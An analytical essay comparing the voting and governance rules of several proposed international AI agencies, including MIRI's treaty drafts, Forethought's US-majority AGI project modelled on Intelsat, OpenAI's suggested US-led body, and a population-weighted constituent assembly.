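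The September text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The drafters offer the treaty as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law, so a gap in its wording may not be deliberate.

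### Fifteen seats and no veto

The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with the same three organs as the OPCW. Every member state has one vote in its Conference of the Parties. Its Executive Council has 15 members, and under *Article III* five of the seats are "for permanent members of the United Nations Security Council". The Conference elects the other ten members by region for two-year terms, five of them each year. Article III calls the five seats "designated", but they are in effect permanent, since no state has to pass a test to keep one.

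The council approves challenge inspections, appoints the director-general and decides whether a state has broken the treaty. If it finds a violation, it can require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which go as far as military strikes on AI hardware. Each member has one vote, and Article III gives no member a veto. The council tries to reach consensus on matters of substance, but votes if it has not done so after 24 hours.

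When all 15 members vote, a majority is eight, so the five permanent members need three elected members to pass or block a decision. If the five voted together, they would decide the outcome in 912 (89 per cent) of the 1,024 ways the ten elected members could vote yes or no. By the same count, the IAEA's 13 designated members would decide the outcome in 99.6 per cent of cases.

Appointing or recalling a director-general takes a two-thirds majority, which is ten votes. The ten elected members could appoint someone whom all five permanent members opposed, but only if all ten voted in favor. The five permanent members could block an appointment or a recall if just one elected member sided with them or was absent.

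The five permanent members can't stop the council from meeting by staying away, because its quorum is also ten and the elected members can reach that without them. At the IAEA, the designated members alone can keep the Board from meeting.

All this assumes that the five permanent members act together, which they rarely do. The United States, Britain and France would need five more votes for a majority, while Russia and China would need six. Eight elected members could send inspectors into the United States or China even if all five permanent members objected. On the Security Council, any one of the five could veto such a decision.

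The drafters say they took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but ISIA's council has to vote for an inspection before it can go ahead, so eight of the 15 members can prevent one by not supporting it. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Under the OPCW's rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, which would take 12 votes out of 15.

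### A majority of what?

The text is unclear on whether a majority means more than half of all members or only of those who vote. Article III requires only "a majority" to approve a challenge inspection. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which seems to mean eight votes however many members attend. For technical changes, such as a new limit on training runs, Article III counts members "present and voting", yet the notes say this step needs a simple majority of council members. The notes also say the voting procedures follow the IAEA statute, which counts only members who vote.

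The difference matters when attendance is low. Suppose ten members attend, including all five permanent members. If the required majority is of votes cast, six members can approve an inspection, and the permanent members can block it on their own because a five-to-five tie is not a majority. If the required majority is of the whole council, approval takes eight votes, and three members can block it. Appointing a director-general would take seven of the ten votes under the first interpretation and all ten under the second.

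Article IV requires a two-thirds vote of the council to exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits. Article III, however, requires two thirds only for the director-general and a majority for all other decisions. If Article IV prevails, the five permanent members would need the votes of five elected members to get an exemption for one of their own companies, but they could block anyone else's with the support of just one.

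The rule for sharing out the ten elected seats is missing altogether. Article III says that Annex A gives the details, but the published treaty ends at Article XV, with no Annex A. These details could change the council a great deal. Of the five regions that the OPCW uses, Western Europe and others already has three of the permanent members, Eastern Europe and Asia have one each, and Africa and Latin America have none. If the annex gave every region two elected seats, the council would look like this:

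| Region | Permanent | Elected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe and others | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Asia | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Africa | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The annex could instead bring every region up to three members, but then the "Western Europe and others" region would get no elected seats, and Germany, Canada and the Netherlands could never sit on the council. Either scheme could be described as "equitable geographic representation". Article III also does not bar an elected member from serving again, so one state could hold a region's elected seat more or less permanently while others in the region wait.

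### The settlement of 1945 as a seat rule

The Security Council's five permanent members got their seats as the principal victors of the Second World War. The United States and China would also rank highest under almost any test of AI capability. Giving the same five countries permanent seats therefore benefits Britain, France and Russia most. Britain and France have serious AI companies but would have to argue for a place among the top five, and Russia would have a harder time still.

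Some of the states that lose out are essential to AI development. MIRI points out that most AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands would have to win an election to sit on the council, as would Japan, Germany, India and South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory for AI chips.

Taiwan's position is worse. The notes suggest it could declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections without signing, as it already does with the NPT. Taiwan would then have a member's obligations but no vote, while China, which claims the island, would sit permanently on the council that approves the inspections.

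The drafters defend the five permanent seats by analogy with the NPT. The five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons are also the permanent members of the Security Council, and the drafters think the NPT would probably have failed without them as central partners. This is a reasonable point about who has to join a treaty, but it doesn't show that those states need reserved seats. The drafters also write in their notes that the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but that Board belongs to the IAEA, which is older than the NPT, and none of the Board's seats are permanent. As precedent for the ten elected seats, they quote the IAEA's rule about the "most advanced" member in each region, but that rule governs designated seats, not elected ones.

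A better argument for the five permanent seats is that the treaty provides for the use of force. Any party may take Protective Actions as a last resort against a project aimed at superintelligence, and the council reviews afterwards whether they were necessary and proportionate. Running such a system without the main nuclear powers on the council would be dangerous. Using the Security Council's list of permanent members also avoids the kind of dispute over criteria that occupied the IAEA for decades, since nobody can argue about who is on it.

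The drawback is that the list will be almost impossible to change. Under Article XIV, every party must accept an amendment, "with no negative votes". If an amendment would remove a permanent member, that member or any other party could block it by voting no. Even the IAEA's lower threshold of two thirds has stalled its 1999 reform of the Board.

One provision would help with the inertia that has held up that reform. An amendment that the council recommends to all parties passes unless even one of them rejects it within 90 days, so governments that never get round to ratifying would count as agreeing. The drafters wanted a rigid procedure so that states could not easily weaken the treaty. But the draft protects the five seats more firmly than the training limits, which a majority of the council can change on a proposal from the agency's technical staff.

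### From fifteen members to two

The notes to the September draft mention the alternative of starting with only the United States and China and bringing in other states later. The drafters preferred the larger body because they wanted to show what governments could build if many of them recognised the danger. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) chose this alternative in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Many of its technical articles are close to those of the September treaty, but its agency is governed very differently.

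The later draft replaces the Conference of the Parties with an Executive Council that "initially consists of the United States of America and the People's Republic of China." The Council takes over the power to set overall policy and adopt the budget. Under its one-line voting rule, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members," so either country can block one.

The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) replaces ISIA's secretariat. Its divisions track chips, check how their owners use them, control research and collect intelligence, among other things. The two governments appoint its director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. The CTB also keeps a whitelist of permitted AI techniques. Each council member can veto the CTB's decisions.

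| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council | 15 members, five of them permanent | The United States and China at first |
| Plenary | One vote per state | None |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both members |
| Choice of director-general | Two thirds of the council | Both members |
| Exemption from training limits | Two thirds of the council | The CTB grants it unless a council member vetoes |
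| Amendment | No state objects | Both members |
| Budget | All states pay | Council members pay |

Because either government can refuse a change, the consensus rule makes the limits on AI hard to loosen, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength, but also hard to tighten. If an algorithmic advance let developers do much more with the same computing power, the director-general could lower the ceiling on training runs, but the lower ceiling would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. It is unclear from the text whether either country could use its veto to end the emergency measure sooner. Under the September treaty, a majority could have kept the new ceiling in place even if the United States or China voted against it.

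Deadlock could favor a government that wanted weaker limits. The agreement's proponents cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the permitted ceiling could achieve what took 27 times as much computing power at the start. The ban on some kinds of AI research is meant to prevent this, but if it were only partly effective, that government could weaken the limits in practice by refusing to agree to new ones and waiting.

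### What other states would get

Any other state that joined would accept the same limits on training, chips and research as the two leaders, but would have no vote on them. It could request a challenge inspection, complain about another member and attend a review conference every three years. The council might also invite it to particular meetings, where it could take part in debate and see sensitive information. It could recommend changes to the agreement to the council, which would consider them but "is not obligated to adopt" them.

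The council can also amend the agreement without these states' consent, so a state could be bound by terms that weren't there when it joined. Under Article XIV, amendments "become effective upon consensus of the Executive Council", and the article doesn't require any other party to ratify them.

Its remaining protection would be to leave, which requires 12 months' notice. During that time, it must place its larger clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment under council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. After it has left, other members may still take Protective Actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The same terms formally apply to the United States and China, but those two can rewrite them.

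The inspection rules would give the United States and China more power than other countries. Suppose a Brazilian company wanted to train a model with slightly more than 10²² FLOP, roughly a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, and "either may withhold approval or require modifications". Article IV provides no appeal. Under the September treaty, the run would have counted as approved if the agency had neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, and Brazil could have raised an excessive delay with a council on which it might have had a seat.

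The September treaty kept information about declared training runs inside the agency unless the agency found a violation. Under the November agreement, the CTB must pass everything it receives or produces to the two leading states and may not "filter or withhold information" from them. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a facility, which limits outright copying. Even so, the United States and China would get a detailed view of every other country's larger AI projects, and those countries would have no equivalent right to see American or Chinese projects.

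In return, members would get access to AI chips and to the permitted uses of AI, and some assurance that nobody was secretly building superintelligence. They would not have to pay towards the regular budget. States that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions. This may be a decent bargain for a country with no prospect of building frontier AI, but it is much less attractive to a country such as France, which would have had a permanent seat under the September draft.

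### Whether anyone else could join the council

Scher and colleagues expect that states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may be included, but they leave the choice of states to negotiation. Article III names only two members and has no procedure for adding a third. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, so both members would have to agree to a newcomer.

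The two members would have good reasons to hesitate before admitting a third. As the rules stand, any new member would get its own veto, so if Russia joined, three governments could block an inspection instead of two. Each might also suspect the other of bringing in an ally. The IAEA's Board added a seat for China with little difficulty, partly because one more vote among 35 barely reduced anyone else's influence.

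MIRI's May 2026 summary gives other countries less hope of joining the council than the full report does. The summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, while the full report describes them only as the initial members. In the abstract of the July 2026 conference version, which has the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still propose a coalition led by the two countries, but do not specify whether the council would remain limited to them.

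The agreement exists in two versions that differ mainly in wording, but one change affects the two governments' control over training. In one version, the rule about American and Chinese inspectors covers runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The other, whose terms the May summary also uses, requires the inspectors' approval for every run above a "Monitored Threshold", with no upper limit. Read literally, this rule would cover the very large runs that the CTB can exempt from the ban, so each government would have two chances to stop such a run, first with its council veto and then through its inspector at the site. Both versions have the same notes on who might join the council.

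### Why two

The case for a council of two begins with the lead that the United States and China hold in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between the two would therefore gain more time than either could by stopping alone, and it could begin once both had signed.

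By those estimates, though, two countries can't be enough for long. The agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary, so other countries have to accept the limits too. Scher and colleagues believe that sufficiently worried American and Chinese leaders could persuade the rest to join, or suppress their AI development if they refused. The plan therefore relies on the two countries' power over everyone else, and the council's membership openly reflects that.

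The other main reason Scher and colleagues give for a council of two is distrust. Governments would have to trust the inspectors of a central agency like ISIA, and according to the notes to the September draft, some might suspect the agency of answering to its most powerful members. The November agreement requires less trust because the United States and China each run their own verification with their own intelligence services, and the CTB supplies both with the same information. Neither has to give up much independence. Scher and colleagues add that an agreement is easier to update when few governments have to consent. This is true of a council of two compared with a council of 15 that needs unanimity, but the September council could decide by majority, so it would probably have found it easier to act than two rivals who both have to agree.

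They also describe a hypothetical path by which the two countries might get there in stages. It starts with a joint declaration and some information sharing, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and later limits that the two test on each other. Other countries then start disclosing information in formats the two have already worked out, and the bilateral system becomes the framework for everyone. Latecomers would get tested rules, but the first two countries would already have made the most important choices.

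### Objections and replies

In an online discussion of the agreement, one reader asked why any superpower would sign away power it could never take back. The reader recalled that after 1945 the Soviet Union turned down an American offer to put nuclear weapons under international control.

MIRI's side replied that the agreement assumes leaders who already fear superintelligence. A state would then choose between membership, with access to chips, and isolation, with the risk that others would disrupt its projects. This explains why most countries would join, but it works less well for the two that matter most, the United States and China, because nobody can isolate them if both stay out. The veto gives them a better reason to join. The Soviet Union objected to the American plan of 1946 because it would have removed the veto over punishments for violators. A council of two that decides by consensus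 avoids that dispute because each member keeps a veto.

The same reader pointed out that an American government could dismiss a Chinese offer as a trick to slow it down, and that a president who believed in the danger would still have to persuade politicians and companies. Governments that weren't worried about superintelligence might also see the agreement as a power grab. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks, and would encourage them with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. Those benefits might win over some governments, but they don't answer the complaint about power, because under the current text only the United States and China would have a vote on later changes.

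Other critics doubted that the arrangement could last. One reported that similar regimes had often broken down in war games, and thought that some country was likely to pull out within thirty years. The agreement's penalties for withdrawal are meant to prevent this, but someone from MIRI conceded in the discussion that they would need a lot of negotiation and that the team had no special expertise in them. As drafted, the penalties would probably deter a middle-sized state, but if the United States or China left, the other would have to enforce them against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but left them out of the agreement's text.

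Another objection was that banning so much research would slow the work needed to make AI safe, since safety researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models. A defender of the plan answered that these researchers could petition the governing body for more computing power, and that a panel of independent experts could check whether they needed it. The agreement does allow exemptions for safety evaluations and other activities that the director-general considers safe. But either council member could veto an exemption, and might do so because the laboratory requesting it was in the rival's country.

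Scher and colleagues acknowledge a danger of authoritarianism, since the agreement would have states monitor data centres and keep track of researchers. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because control of the first superintelligence might then rest with between one and ten people. They suggest multilateral controls as one safeguard against abuse. The September draft is stronger on this point, because ten of its 15 council members would have to keep winning elections, while the November council answers to no other state.

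## Blueprints that give the United States the largest share

Under MIRI's agreement of November 2025, China could veto anything the United States proposed. Two months later, the research group Forethought published a plan that gives the United States more than half the votes and leaves China out of the founding group. It also aims for governments to build advanced AI together instead of banning it.

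Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the plan, describes it in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) as closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications, and he does not plan to take it further. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but he gives exact numbers so that readers can criticise them.

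### Nine founders

The founders would be the members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Each would invest in the project and receive equity, and its share of the votes would match its share of the equity.

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
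| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |
| All countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% | Unclear |

Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent and share in the profits but would have no vote. The last 10 per cent would be given to countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. The plan calls for votes in proportion to equity, but its draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, so it is unclear whether this 10 per cent would carry votes.

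Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, each would hold just under 2 per cent and get a seat. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand, one of the eight, would hold well below 1 per cent and might not get a seat.

### What 52 per cent can decide

Most decisions need a simple majority, and all the other members together would have at most 48 per cent of the votes. The United States could therefore make these decisions alone, and the others could not make them without it. By the Banzhaf measure, the United States would have all the power over these decisions.

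Major decisions require a double majority of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision with its own votes. To pass one, it would need another 14⅔ percentage points of the vote and the agreement of five other founders.

If all eight other founders agreed, the vote would be 67 per cent, a third of a point more than necessary. If they held equal shares, losing one would reduce the total to about 65 per cent, and the United States would need the remaining votes from later investors. With the minimum of five founders, the total would be only 61 per cent.

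Counting how many founders consent protects the smaller ones much better than their equity does. Any four founders could block a major decision by withholding consent, even though four equal shares would come to only 7.5 per cent of the votes. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all sided with the United States, the United States would still need one of the four chip-supplying countries, so those four could block the decision together.

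### Differences between the plan and its draft treaty

The plan comes with a plain-English draft treaty that leaves out the requirement for the founders' consent, perhaps by oversight. Major decisions would need only two thirds of the votes, so the United States could get the extra 14⅔ points it needs from later investors and overrule all eight other founders. It could also amend the treaty this way, because amendments count as major decisions.

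Another gap concerns the equity that companies buy. Neither text explains whether shares without a vote still count towards the total. If they do, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes whoever buys the rest. If they don't, its share depends on the buyers:

| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% gift carry votes? | Voting equity | US share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52% |
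| Countries | No | 90 | 58% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 68% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 78% |

The United States has two thirds of the votes by itself in both cases where companies buy everything, and it would also have two thirds at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 per cent. The founders' consent would then be the only check on major decisions, and under the draft treaty there would be no check. The draft invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most companies of that size are American.

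The plan's list of major decisions covers the AI's basic aims, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. The draft treaty adds several more, including the choice of company to do the work, which countries are in good standing, and enforcement. Neither list includes the budget.

Neither list mentions permission to train models outside the project. Under the draft, members need the project's approval for any outside training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. If approval is an ordinary decision, the United States could allow runs by its own companies and refuse similar runs by German or Japanese ones. Because enforcement is a major decision, the United States could also block any penalty for an American company that trained without permission. The draft requires oversight to check that approved models cannot meaningfully automate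 AI research, but it does not specify who would check.

### Intelsat's first voting rule

This plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States founded Intelsat with a small group of allies in 1964. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It kept those countries and the UN out of the talks, partly because it expected them to prefer one vote per state.

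The founders based each member's votes on its expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from its international telephone traffic and turned into a quota. Under the 1964 treaty, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), a member paid its quota of the costs, owned that share of the satellites and held that share of the votes. The method suited the United States, which made the most international calls and could also count domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, such as those to Hawaii.

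Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent. The founders' quotas shrank in proportion as other countries joined, but the newcomers could never have more than 17 per cent between them. According to the paper, this kept the American share above 50.5 per cent. The two figures don't quite fit together, since a cut of 17 per cent would take 60.1 down to 49.9. A minimum of 50.5 per cent would require a starting share of about 61 per cent. Either way, the United States was meant to keep its majority however many countries joined.

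Intelsat's members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. But fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, contracts, launches and charges, needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. To pass one of these, the United States needed about 31 per cent of the votes held by others, almost exactly the proportion it would need for a major decision in MacAskill's plan. Intelsat's list was broader in that it gave the allies a say over the budget.

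The allies' power to block was also temporary in some cases. If the members had not agreed on certain budgets, contracts or launches within sixty days, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States could then proceed with their support even if every European member objected. The United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

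In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Votes could still matter, since an ally that knows it will lose a vote has little reason to insist on one. The United States also had influence outside the votes, because an American company, COMSAT, managed the system for the members.

### How the American share fell

The 1964 treaty was explicitly temporary. It required the members to report on permanent terms by 1969 and the United States to call a conference to discuss those terms. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973 and ended the American majority.

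Each member's votes still depended on its use, and the members now adjusted them as use changed. But under Article IX of the new agreement, no board member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The other members divided any excess equally, which helped small users most. For example, if a country accounted for 52 per cent of the use on a board of 21, it would cast 40 per cent of the votes, and each of the other twenty members would gain 0.6 of a percentage point.

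A decision of substance could pass in two ways. The first required the support of at least four board members who together held two thirds of the votes. A country with 40 per cent of the votes could block this route by itself, because the others would have only 60 per cent. The second required the support of all but three board members, whatever their combined share of the votes. On a board of twenty, 17 members could overrule the United States and two allies, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

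The decline continued long after 1973. By 1996 COMSAT held 19 per cent of Intelsat's investment, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. This was still the largest share among 139 members, but it was less than half the cap. Because investment was tied to use, the American share had fallen further than the negotiators of 1971 had required. Competition from cables and private satellites then undermined the organisation, and its members privatised it in 2001.

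The United States could have blocked the permanent agreement. It could take effect only if two thirds of the existing members accepted it and those members held two thirds of the quotas, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The United States held more than half the quotas, and the 1964 treaty would have stayed in force until something replaced it. INTELSAT is therefore a case of a leading state agreeing to give up control of an international body.

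The United States agreed mainly because it had already got what it wanted. Forethought explains that it had promised a later renegotiation in exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms. Everyone expected America's technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans thought they would bargain from a stronger position later. The United States cared most about early choices, above all the type of satellite, and tried to prolong the first arrangement as long as it could.

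### Whether the same would happen in AI

MacAskill's plan copies the United States' original majority in Intelsat but leaves out the rule that later reduced it. The United States holds a fixed 52 per cent however much AI it uses or builds, so it would keep its majority even if it fell behind in AI. New investors buy from the 23 per cent set aside for them, so they do not dilute the American share.

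The draft treaty calls itself an interim arrangement. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Unlike Intelsat's treaty, it sets no principles for those terms, and it doesn't say what happens if the members fail to agree. The United States could block any amendment in the meantime.

The timing of renegotiation is also a problem. Intelsat's members renegotiated after the satellites were working, but by then other countries had some prospect of building their own. After AGI arrives, the country with half the project's data centres on its territory might need its partners much less. Forethought accepts that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its lead in AI to grow, which is reasonable to expect if AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI.

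The allies have one advantage over those of 1964. The United States could build satellites without its allies then, but it can't currently make the most advanced AI chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought thinks the allies might therefore hold out for better terms. They would have to do so early, because their leverage would shrink once the United States had its own factories or enough chips to build AGI.

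The AGI project would also face less competition than Intelsat did. Telephone companies could move their traffic from Intelsat to cables or regional satellites, but the project's members would agree to stop training frontier models anywhere else. So the American share would probably not fall as it did at Intelsat unless the founding treaty required it to.

### Why the plan gives one country a majority

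MacAskill gives three main reasons for a US majority. He assumes that no such project can succeed without the United States, and that the United States would not join with less influence. A single government with a majority can also decide routine matters quickly. Finally, he thinks the most likely alternative is American dominance without any international control, through either a government project or private companies.

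The last reason matters most. A project in which the United States needs the agreement of five other governments for its most important decisions clearly gives more protection against a dictatorship built on AI than one in which it needs none. But the draft treaty weakens that protection by omitting the requirement for the founders' consent. If the protection failed, the plan's other aim, a temporary monopoly on AGI, would make the failure worse because there would be no rival developer to limit the damage.

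Under the plan, the United States would accept limits in return for partners who share the cost, contribute researchers and give the project priority access to chips. Sharing the cost matters if the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as the plan projects. If the United States still preferred to go alone, the partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close.

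The plan does not rely on votes alone to hold the United States to the agreement:

- Half the computing power would be outside the United States, in the other founding countries.
- The data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to them.
- Each founder would hold a part of the encrypted model weights, and it would take six founders to unlock them.
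- Under the draft treaty, limits on the AI's design should keep it from being loyal to any one country or person.

These measures address the danger that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI existed, which no voting rule could prevent. A founder that could shut down the data centres would have some power even after losing every vote. The weights are harder to protect, because a model normally has to be decrypted while it runs, and whoever controls the building might then copy it. The plan calls for protecting the weights only "if technically feasible".

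The United States is also unlikely to accept the kill switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, concedes this in a footnote and suggests a milder variant. Each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. With equal investments, and chips allocated in proportion to them, a smaller founder might control about 2 per cent of the computing power. Most of the founders would have to act together to make much difference.

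### China and the rest of the world

The plan does not propose China as a founder because it assumes the United States would refuse. It encourages China to join later, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this easier. Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", as it does at the World Trade Organization.

Intelsat is a partial precedent for Chinese membership. Taiwan's government, which had signed the 1971 agreement as the Republic of China, withdrew in December 1976, and the People's Republic joined in August 1977. Beijing evidently did not object in principle to an organisation in which the United States had the most votes. But it gained access to an existing telephone system and had to give up little. To join the AGI project, it would have to stop its own companies from training frontier models without the project's approval, on terms that its main rival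 could largely set.

China would get little reassurance from its vote. Even if it bought all the equity on offer, 23 per cent of the total, it could not block a major decision alone, because that takes more than a third of the votes. It could block one together with the eight smaller founders, but they are mostly American allies. If China did not invest but accepted the training ban, it would receive about 1 per cent of the total equity as its share of the gift to countries in good standing.

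If China refused to join, the project would exclude it from AI-related trade. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and sponsored a rival satellite organisation, which remained small. But China is a much stronger competitor in AI, so without China the project might never gain the monopoly that is meant to give the project time for caution. Forethought says racing or conflict could result.

The plan calls its founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but possibly the only feasible way to get any real international control. It also acknowledges that it "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI", which is a good summary of the objection for a government outside the group.

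Weighting votes by investment adds a conflict of interest, because the members who decide which outside projects may go ahead would also profit from blocking them. Intelsat had a similar problem because many of its investors were national telephone monopolies that could influence which satellite companies operated in their countries. GAO reports that the US Department of Justice found Intelsat dominated some markets partly because its investors could keep rivals out. COMSAT replied that Intelsat no longer had substantial market dominance. In an AGI project, a majority could block a competitor out of self-interest and cite safety as the reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the concern was real.

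MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself relatively slowly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make companies work out how to control it. Both would weaken the case for giving any group of governments a monopoly.

### OpenAI's suggestion of May 2026

OpenAI has also suggested that the United States should lead, but it did not propose a voting rule. Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, told reporters on 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He thought the United States could use its technical lead to set up the body.

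Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* quotes him as hoping to "have countries around the world, including China, potentially participate". He compared the body to the IAEA and spoke of linking the AI safety institutes that several governments already run. It was unclear whether the White House supported the idea.

None of the reports mentions a board, a way to choose its members or a rule for counting votes, so "led by the United States" could describe very different arrangements. The United States has been influential at the IAEA since the beginning with one vote on the Board. At Intelsat in 1964, it had about 60 per cent of the votes and its own company ran the system. China might accept the first arrangement, since it already sits on the IAEA's Board, but it would have much less reason to accept the second.

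OpenAI returned to the subject in September. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) describes a blog post in which the company asked the US government to build on existing bodies, such as its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI, including standards for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. Governments could agree on such standards without creating a board, but if they wanted an agency to enforce them, they would still have to decide how much the American vote should count.

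## Votes by population or computing power

The United States would have about 4 per cent of the votes in an AI agency if votes followed population, and about 72 per cent if they followed computing power. Rufo Guerreschi, who runs a small non-profit in Geneva called the Trustless Computing Association, has proposed basing votes on population and economic size. No published blueprint seems to base them on computing power, but the idea is appealing because an agency can limit AI development only with the help of the countries that have the chips.

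### An assembly to write the treaty

Guerreschi proposes a step that the MIRI and Forethought drafts omit, a constituent assembly whose delegates would write the treaty. He takes the idea from the 1787 convention that drafted the US constitution. A few states would agree on rules for the assembly, dozens more would join them, and the delegates would decide by majority, so no country could veto the result. The treaty would set up one agency to ban dangerous AI, another to certify secure computer systems, and a jointly owned laboratory costing at least $15 billion.

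Guerreschi's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), an early version of the plan, gives no vote weights. In 2024, the website of the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, his campaign for the assembly, based them "primarily on population size and GDP". Citizens of the member states would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates, and another 5 per cent would be chosen at random. Governments would presumably send the rest. The United States and China could each join at any time, but neither would take part until both had joined.

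Guerreschi counts GDP toward votes because more than three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. Under the treaty, nearly everyone in the member states would have to be able to read and get online by a set date, and the influence of GDP would fall to zero over that period.

He does not say how much population and GDP would each count at the start, or how long the change would take. Guerreschi's *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva* mentions only "a fixed number of years". If the two counted equally at first, three of the largest members would have roughly these shares:

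| | World population | World GDP | Votes at the start | Votes once GDP no longer counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4% | 26% | 15% | 4% |
| China | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| India | 18% | 4% | 11% | 18% |

The United States would lose nearly three quarters of its votes, while China would keep all of its votes and India would overtake both. American negotiators seem very unlikely to agree to this. The rule would also give rich members a reason to delay improving schools and internet access in poor countries, since they would lose votes as these improved. A firm end date would remove that incentive, but the plan has both a date and a condition, and it is unclear what would happen if the date arrived before the condition was met.

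GDP is also an odd stand-in for literacy. If the worry is that some people can't take part, the assembly could count only the people who can. Counting GDP gives a Swiss citizen about four times the weight of a Pole who reads just as well and has the same internet connection.

The American precedent offers little guidance on how to weight votes, because every state delegation at the convention of 1787 had one vote, however many people it represented. Guerreschi's *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* goes back to counting states for ratification, and the charter becomes binding once 65 per cent of the participating states ratify it. India would therefore have far more influence than Estonia over the charter's wording, but the same influence over whether it took effect.

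### Bonuses for early joiners and superpowers

Guerreschi would temporarily give extra votes to the superpowers and to states that join early, though he does not say how many votes or for how long. According to *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, the first seven states would get temporary economic and political advantages and would agree on the first version of the assembly's rules. This makes some sense, because they would be putting money and diplomatic effort into an organisation that might never exist. But they would also be writing rules that favour themselves, and there would be little assurance that the advantages were temporary unless the rules included an expiry date that the early joiners couldn't change.

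The terms offered to the superpowers vary from text to text. The Annapolis proposal would let the United States and China join on equal terms or with "moderately higher" power. In its *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, the Initiative is willing to give them "substantial more voting weight" in both the assembly that drafts the treaty and the finished agency.

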